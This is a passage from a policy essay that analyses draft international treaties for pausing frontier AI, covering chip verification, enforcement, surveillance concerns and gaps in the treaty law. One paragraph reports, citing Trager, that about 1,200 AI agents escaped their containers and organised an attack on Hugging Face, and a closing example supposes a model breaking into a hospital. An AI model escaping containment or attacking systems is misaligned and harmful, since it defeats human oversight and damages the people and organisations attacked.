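Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Scher and colleagues agree, at least for large clusters. They expect intelligence agencies to easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably find those with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A cluster of 100,000 of these could reach the ban threshold in under three hours.

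The drafters reply that a secret data centre needs many suppliers, technicians and researchers, any of whom could report it, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. This answer is reasonable for large clusters but poor for research because, as they concede, a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They rely on chip controls and the threat of force to stop countries outside the agreement from catching up. In *The Perils of Pausing AI*, the Washington Free Beacon doubts that this can work, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argues that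 American military protection did more than the treaty to dissuade US allies from building them.

Counting the countries that acquired nuclear weapons does not show how many would have done so without the treaty. The criticism is still serious for the MIRI draft, because the reasoning behind that draft allows for no failures. A treaty that could tolerate a few failures would need a more modest goal, such as making dangerous training slower and easier to detect.

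The agreement would let governments track chips and researchers, and critics fear that authoritarian leaders would abuse this power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Their argument depends on superintelligence arriving soon and obeying its owners. Even readers who accept it could ask for a less concentrated council, stricter limits on surveillance and a court where researchers could appeal.

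Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, raise a related worry that regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, and they want governments to develop verification technology now so that rivals could reach an agreement later.

The MIRI draft would forgo the benefits that better models could bring to medicine and science. It accepts this loss, but notes that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could authorise larger training runs for uses such as medical technology. It argues against waiting to pause until later because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how developers train it.

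That last point now counts against their draft. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Fist and colleagues describe current AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Trager reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their containers in spring 2026 and organised an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A draft that left such models running under light supervision would leave the danger in place. A version for 2027 would have to restrict some uses of existing models too, which would lose more of the benefits of AI and require more surveillance.

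### What the drafters left unwritten

None of the three drafts covers reservations, which is risky because general treaty law would then apply. Miotti's text would leave room for a military exemption like country A's. Because the MIRI draft creates an organisation, its Executive Council would presumably have to accept any reservation, so the United States and China could block each other's exemptions and would together control everyone else's.

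The MIRI draft has no rule on ratification or entry into force. Without one, the Vienna Convention would require every negotiating state to consent, so inviting 50 countries would give each of them a way to delay the agreement. A better draft would require ratification by the United States and China, and by states that together hold a minimum share of the world's AI chips, much as the Montreal Protocol set a minimum share of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances. The conditional treaty also needs an exit clause, since withdrawal would be uncertain under general treaty law.

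In the website version, each party "shall not develop" superintelligence, whereas in the November draft each party "does not develop" it. The rest of the November text makes the intention to be bound fairly clear, but a government accused of a breach could argue that "does not" creates no binding duty, which "shall" would have prevented. The drafters also leave several definitions to annexes that nobody has written, including what counts as an AI chip and which factories need monitoring.

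No draft gives a court or arbitrators the power to bind the parties. Miotti leaves disputes to negotiation, and the MIRI draft gives them to its council, where a finding against China would presumably need China's vote. The drafts also have no rule on compensation. If a permitted model broke into the hospital in D, the hospital would have only the negligence claim it has today.
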